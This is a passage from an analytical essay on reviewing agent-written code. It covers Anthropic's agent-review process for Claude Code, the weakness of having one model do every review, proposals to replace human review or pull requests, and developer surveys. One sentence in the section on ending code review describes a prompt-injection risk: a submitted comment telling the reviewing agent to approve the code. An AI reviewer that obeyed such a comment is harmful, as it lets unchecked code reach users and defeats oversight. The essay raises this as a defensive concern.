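Kelley's question is a good one, but this time the tests only had to show that the new program behaved like the old one, which is easier than showing that the old one was free of bugs. The 19 faults prove that the tests weren't sufficient even for that. Agents reviewed every piece and Sumner read a large part of the code himself, so "unreviewed" is too strong.

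The port went into wide use. Anthropic has shipped it in Claude Code since June, according to Sumner, and Willison (2026), an independent developer, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks other teams could do the same if they have an extremely thorough test suite, an engineer who knows the code very well and a large budget. The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

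Few agent-written changes meet those conditions. A port can be compared with a complete working program. GitHub's shopping assistant does something new, so no existing test could have shown that its mug should cost $12.50.

### Fewer human readers on the Claude Code team

The team that makes Claude Code uses agents to review everyday changes. Claude writes about 90 percent of the team's code. Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team has moved most of the reading to machines. The team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one person involved, who can be the author. Many changes may therefore reach users without a second person reading them.

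Claude first runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the diff without seeing how the first one wrote it. Once a pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. Another set of checks covers security. A failed test or an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

A classifier then estimates the risk and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Some parts of the program always need a person. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's response to the team's account, lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that control CI among them. After the merge, Anthropic's own employees use the new code first. If something goes wrong, the team can turn the feature off or undo the change in the main code.

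This process works with stacks. If an agent puts a risky database change in one layer and routine display code in another, the classifier could require two approvals for the first and none for the second. If both were in one large pull request, two people would have to approve everything. But a classifier that rates each layer separately could mark both the catalogue and the product cards as harmless, and then nobody would notice the price in cents. Having the classifier rate the combined diff as well would be safer.

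The team judges the process by how much of people's time it takes, including time spent repairing bad code. It tracks approvals, comments and waiting time for each pull request, and treats reverts and incidents as a warning that it has cut that time too much. From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40 percent.

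Those are impressive results, but they describe shares rather than totals. Suppose that the number of merges exactly doubled and the share of reverts fell by exactly 40 percent, from an invented starting point of 5 percent:

```
June         1,000 merged, 5% reverted = 50 reverts
September    2,000 merged, 3% reverted = 60 reverts
```

The average change became safer, but the team had slightly more failures overall. With the true figures, total failures could have risen or fallen.

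It is also unclear from the figures which part of the process helped, and the models improved during the same months. A chart in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) shows model releases on 9 June, 30 June, 24 July and 1 September, and Anthropic's staff may have had each model earlier. A better model makes fewer mistakes in writing code and catches more in review, so the share of reverts could have fallen under the old process too.

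The introduction of AI review can't explain the fall by itself. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported in March that agents were already reviewing nearly every pull request at the company. Later improvements to those agents may have helped, but so may the tests, the gradual releases or the author's own checks.

Splitting work into smaller pull requests would lower the percentage that are reverted even if the team made just as many mistakes. Suppose a team delivers 100 features as 100 pull requests and reverts 10 of them, a rate of 10 percent. If it delivers the same features as 200 pull requests and still has to revert 10, the rate is 5 percent. A summer of small, easy fixes would also produce fewer reverts than a summer of redesigns. Reverts would fall too if the team turned off more faulty features with a switch instead of undoing the code, even if there were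 just as many faults.

To separate these causes, the team would need to keep some similar projects on the old process but with the same models, much as Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted agents at different times. It could also have the classifier send a random sample of low-risk changes to human reviewers and count what they found, which would show how much human review would have caught.

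Anthropic sells the tools, so it has a strong commercial reason to present the process as a success. In November it launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*). *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), which Anthropic published on the same day, says that agents on the Claude Code team also commonly repair failed tests, answer review comments and settle merge conflicts. In a stack, those tasks would include the cascading rebases.

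### When every reviewer is the same model

paddo admires the Claude Code team's process but points out that every reviewer in it is Claude. This matters because several votes are worth much more if the voters make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses one defect in five:

```
three reviewers with unrelated mistakes    0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% missed
three reviewers with the same blind spot   20% missed
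```

paddo replayed real changes from a large codebase and found that a model often fails the same way on repeated attempts. Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts at one change, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

Records of paddo's own work also support this. In 51 cases between 20 September and 27 October, another company's model reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them it found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and in 29 it found at least one serious bug. One of these bugs made the program count a refund twice after a payment request timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, so somebody has to check them.

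paddo calls these numbers rough, and they are. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, a single pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, and some of the code changed between the two reviews. The records also don't include a second review by Claude for comparison, and a second reading by the same model might have found some of these bugs too. Still, a second model is cheap to add, and it would be a sensible choice for the last reading of a stack's combined diff, where one missed assumption can affect every layer.

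More agent review isn't always better, because each round of corrections can introduce new bugs for the next round to find. One of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review in a night. According to paddo, the team now stops the reviewer after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

Anthropic's process also makes review less effective at spreading knowledge of the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes the team's view that nobody keeps a complete picture of the program in mind. That may be unavoidable at this pace, but it means fewer people will recognise from memory that a number in one layer doesn't fit the code in another, so the team depends more on tests, written contracts and quick repairs.

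### Should agents replace human reviewers?

Some people want to go further and end mandatory human review. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end, because agents produce more than people can read and tired reviewers approve plausible code without properly checking it. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review. Monperrus would have other agents check most changes, and have people review only high-risk code, new designs and cases where the law requires a responsible person.

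If this is right, stacks only postpone the problem. They may help a person read 1,700 lines properly, but they don't help much if that person receives 17,000. In Google's JUnit migration, reviewers remained the bottleneck after Google had divided the work, which supports that part of the argument.

The claim that agents can already do everything a human reviewer does has much weaker support. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies partly on tests of how well agents fix bugs, not how well they notice them in someone else's code. He also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, meaning that the same code always gets the same review. Language models' output generally varies between runs, which is why Google's migration tool tried every file three times.

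In a reply titled *The End of Code Review?*, Vaughan (2026) cites a benchmark from March in which agents could handle only about 40 percent of review tasks, and concludes that teams need several levels of review, depending on the risk. Current models are considerably better than the ones in that benchmark, but in the more recent tests described earlier, AI reviewers missed many interactions between pull requests.

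Monperrus addresses several objections. To reduce shared blind spots, he would use several different models and, for security, specialised ones. He thinks teams should settle design questions in separate documents, because reviewers of individual pull requests rarely raise them. He concedes that nobody has fully solved the problem of hidden instructions. Someone could submit code with a comment that instructs the reviewing agent to approve it, and a human reviewer wouldn't obey such a comment.

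His exceptions bring his position closer to the Claude Code team's than the title suggests, since both would still have people approve the riskiest changes. They disagree mostly about how many changes need human approval, and the right number probably varies by team. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, contrasts a solo developer who has no users with a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. The solo developer can reasonably let agents approve nearly everything, while a mistake by the team could affect many users.

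### Reviewing inside the agent's conversation

Another proposal keeps human reviewers but drops the pull request. Zed, which makes a code editor, has built Delta, a tool in which developers write, review and merge code within their conversations with agents. A reviewer can open a side conversation with its own copy of the files and ask the agent to explain or revise something. Comments stay attached to the code as it changes. Treude and Baltes report that by 16 September, 33 people had merged 570 changes to Delta itself this way.

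This could help with the interactions that stacks hide, because a reviewer can ask the agent about code outside the diff. But the reviewer has to think of the question, and the agent can give a confident wrong answer.

Hardly anyone has adopted a replacement for pull requests. Of the 50 documents that Treude and Baltes read, 44 included a position on pull requests. Eleven of those were in favor of replacing them, and five of the eleven came from Zed or from press coverage of Zed. Only Zed reported using its replacement, and only on Delta's own code. Zed's founder says the company still accepts pull requests for its editor because it doesn't want to "strand contributors to prove a point".

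Outside contributors are the hardest group to provide for, because they don't take part in a company's conversations with its agents. One suggestion is that they submit a prompt instead of code. Alejandro Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, proposes that maintainers improve the prompt and have their own agent write the code. The two documents that outline such a system don't name a project that uses it. A prompt is much shorter than a 1,721-line diff, but an agent could still carry out a good prompt badly, so somebody or something has to check the code.

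Treude and Baltes found no measurements of whether any of the proposed methods improves review. They plan an experiment in which developers review agent-written changes using either the diff alone or the diff with the prompt, a short explanation, or the full record of the agent's session. They will measure defects found, false reports, and time taken. None of the four versions splits the change into stacked diffs.

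## Surveys and interviews with developers

Surveys can show how reviewers experience large changes and what they think would help, though they can't count missed defects. The largest recent one is *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had heavy review loads, and then emailed a survey to a random sample of the company's reviewers in July and August 2026. About 9 percent replied, giving 2,590 usable responses. The company is unnamed, but three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and the fourth did the work as an intern there.

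Large changes were the most frequent of the 21 problems in the survey. Forty-seven percent of respondents said that at least half the pull requests they reviewed were too large. Among those who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding, 60 percent said oversized pull requests were now more common and 13 percent said they were less common. Sixty-two percent found it hard to keep up with the amount of code to review, while 18 percent didn't. People who struggle with review may have been more likely to answer, so the survey could overstate these problems.

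The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. At the pace Knaisoma recommends, reviewing GitHub's 1,721-line shopping assistant would take most or all of that time. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7 percent of their time on review, or 2.8 hours of a 40-hour week.

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the survey. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that*, reports that 67 percent said pull requests had grown, and 45 percent called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe these results, but Newman and colleagues found much the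 same thing without such a sponsor.

Engineering Enablement's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* found that the median pull request grew from 44 to 72 lines in a year, which also fits the impression of growth. However, a 72-line pull request hardly needs to be split into a stack.

Other survey results are harder to interpret. Kerner also cites the software company BairesDev, which found that 67 percent of developers spend more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year ago. That could be true even if their total review time hadn't changed, because more of the code now comes from AI. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers, and more than a third said AI-generated code takes more effort to review than human-written code, according to Built In's *96 Percent of Developers Don’t Trust AI-Generated Code. What Now?* The remaining majority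 may have noticed no difference or found AI-generated code easier to review.

### What reviewers find helpful

Newman and colleagues asked people which of 14 strategies they had used or seen, and which two of those had helped most. The last column below is the second figure divided by the first, which estimates how often people who had used or seen a strategy put it in their top two.

| Strategy | Used or seen | In top two | Top two among those who knew it |
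|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Request review only when a change is ready | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| Block pull requests above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | 35% |

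Blocking oversized pull requests ranked seventh overall, but few respondents had seen it tried. Among those who had, about three in five put it in their top two, which would rank it about fourth. This measure inflates the rank of rare strategies a little, since someone who had seen only two strategies would have little choice about which to pick.

The survey had no question about splitting or stacking changes. An author could meet a size limit by submitting a stack, opening independent pull requests or leaving out part of the feature. Requiring authors to split large changes came up only in the interviews, where one developer who recommended it was spending more than 20 hours a week on review.

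The two most popular strategies require more of the author. A stack could support them, because developers who must state each layer's purpose have a reason to think it through. However, 49 percent of respondents said authors were now more often unable to explain a change when asked, while 26 percent said less often. If an agent splits the change and writes the descriptions, the developer can submit the stack without having read any of it.

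*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. Few rejected such changes on principle. Respondents' willingness to review one depended on whether it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, and evidence beyond a passing CI run. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge. Splitting a change limits the scope of each part, but the team still has to provide the reason, the evidence and the responsible person.

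### AI review hasn't made it easier to keep up

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82 percent of respondents had used AI to help them review. Of the respondents who had used it, 78 percent reported better reviews and 68 percent faster ones, but as a group they had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't.

This doesn't mean that AI review slows people down. One interviewee built a review agent because reviews were at risk of taking up the whole working day, so heavy workloads probably lead people to adopt these tools. Each review could also get faster while the backlog grows, if enough new pull requests arrive, and the same could happen with stacks.

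Respondents also doubted how thorough these reviews were. Fifty-four percent said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46 percent worried at least that often that they hadn't looked closely enough themselves after relying on AI.

### Feeling able to review a change

Only 26 percent of respondents to LeadDev's survey were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58 percent said they understood the intent but not every detail. Smaller diffs might help with the details, but they would help less with judging how a change affects the wider system. Only 18 percent said reviewers regularly had enough context to do that, and a reviewer who sees only one diff in the stack has even less.

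Seventy-one percent of the reviewers Newman and colleagues asked said their reviews now focused more on matters such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. Many design questions concern the whole feature, so a reviewer may need to see the complete stack to answer them. Forty-four percent said that authors now discussed designs with them less before submitting code, while 20 percent disagreed. Planning the split could restore some of that discussion if the developer directing the agent shares the plan with future reviewers.

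These answers can show whether a diff felt manageable, but not whether splitting helps reviewers find defects, because reviewers can't report mistakes they never saw. Someone who approves the catalogue and the cards without noticing that a mug will cost $1250 may feel that both reviews went well. In the experiments by di Biase and Fregnan, too, participants' impressions did not reliably match what they found. Newman and colleagues themselves warn that a strategy people call helpful may not be effective.

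Employers often lack the figures to correct developers' impressions. Only 22 percent of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations tracked defects that reached the live product, and 24 percent said they tracked no review measures. Such a team could adopt stacks and like them without ever learning whether its reviewers were missing more interactions between layers.

If how a change feels makes reviewers start sooner, stacks may get earlier reviews, though not necessarily better ones.

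### Deciding how much to give the agent

Some experienced developers avoid large changes by giving the agent less to do at once. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) is a study of what four well-known programmers wrote about their work with agents in 2025. Armin Ronacher, creator of the web framework Flask, wrote, "I generally create PR-sized chunks that I can review." Mitchell Hashimoto, developer of the terminal program Ghostty, deliberately didn't ask an agent for a full feature, partly because smaller pieces are easier to review and understand.

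Peter Steinberger, who runs three to eight agents at once, thinks about the "blast radius" of a task, meaning how many files it will touch and how long it will take. Ververs and colleagues count this as sizing work for review, but his stated reason was that several large changes at once make it hard to keep commits separate or undo a mistake. He also said that he didn't read most of the code, and that he had tried pull requests but stopped using them because working without them was faster. Simon Willison didn't discuss dividing tasks but wrote that he could review and merge only one significant change at a time.

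These four very capable people describe what works for them, and none mentions using a stack. Ronacher might submit his chunks as independent pull requests, or merge each one before starting the next.

Ververs and colleagues then asked a wider group who should do various tasks, the developer or the agent. They recruited through personal contacts and LinkedIn, and kept 242 responses from August and September 2026. Most of the respondents who named a country worked in Germany, so the figures don't represent developers in general. These were the answers for "splitting work into human-reviewable chunks":

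| | Mostly or only the human | About equally | Mostly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use coding agents (163) | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| People who don't (62) | 55% | 31% | 14% |

The four programmers had led Ververs and colleagues to expect that people would keep this task for themselves. Agent users were more willing to hand it over, though 86 percent still wanted a human to make the final decision that a change was ready to ship. Their willingness shows trust in agents but doesn't establish that agents choose good boundaries, and agents varied widely at this in the tests described earlier. The question also didn't separate proposing a split from approving it.

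The survey also gives some idea of how much planning developers will tolerate. Respondents chose between handing a task to the agent with a clear division of labour and working on it closely with the agent, which takes continuous attention. Among agent users, 34 percent leaned towards working closely on a familiar task that was easy to check, compared with 78 percent on an unfamiliar task with subtle requirements.

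Developers may accept frequent stops between layers on difficult features but resent them on routine ones. One respondent wanted the agent to work alone but raise a few important decisions at "checkpoints", which is close to how Sellers would run a planned split. Another wanted no collaboration and dreamed of being "freed from the shackles of my screens".

### Complaints about many small pull requests

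Neither survey asked developers what they disliked about stacks. But several people Newman and colleagues interviewed complained about problems that stacks could worsen or, in one case, ease.

An engineering manager could produce five pull requests a day, but each one brought extra work that slowed them down, such as answering comments, restarting builds and "babysitting the pull requests". Stacking multiplies that work. If each pull request needs 15 minutes of it (an invented figure), a feature split into four pull requests needs an hour instead of 15 minutes. An agent can do some of this work, including the cascading rebases, but a person may still have to follow four discussions.

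Some interviewees said they were switching between changes more often. Reviewing related changes together can limit this, and 21 percent of survey respondents had started doing so more. The layers of a stack are closely related, and one person who reviews them together also has a better chance of noticing how they interact. But that reviewer has to wait until all the layers exist, whereas GitHub advises checking the bottom layer before the agent continues. A reviewer could check the bottom layer early and look at it again with the rest.

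Notifications were another annoyance. One developer described authors who push whatever the agent produced, ask colleagues for a review and expect them to catch the problems. Each layer of a stack can generate its own review request, and a correction at the bottom can send reviewers back to layers they have already approved. Keeping the upper layers as drafts until the lower ones are stable should prevent much of this. Some interviewees already used drafts to show that a change wasn't stable.

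A software architect was reluctant to automate review fully because review was the "main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". If a team assigns each layer of a stack to a different reviewer, each person will learn less about the whole feature, and the team may lose some of that understanding.

One developer complained that their team had several interdependent pull requests open at once, which made it impossible to tell what merging one would do. Stacking them could ease this by settling the merge order, though reviewers would still have to work out whether the changes fit together.

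Waiting may be the most serious problem. Forty-one percent of survey respondents felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and interviewees said this came partly from wanting to unblock colleagues. One said authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". In a stack, nothing can merge until the bottom layer does, so its reviewer is likely to feel this pressure most. A mistake in that layer can also affect every layer above it.
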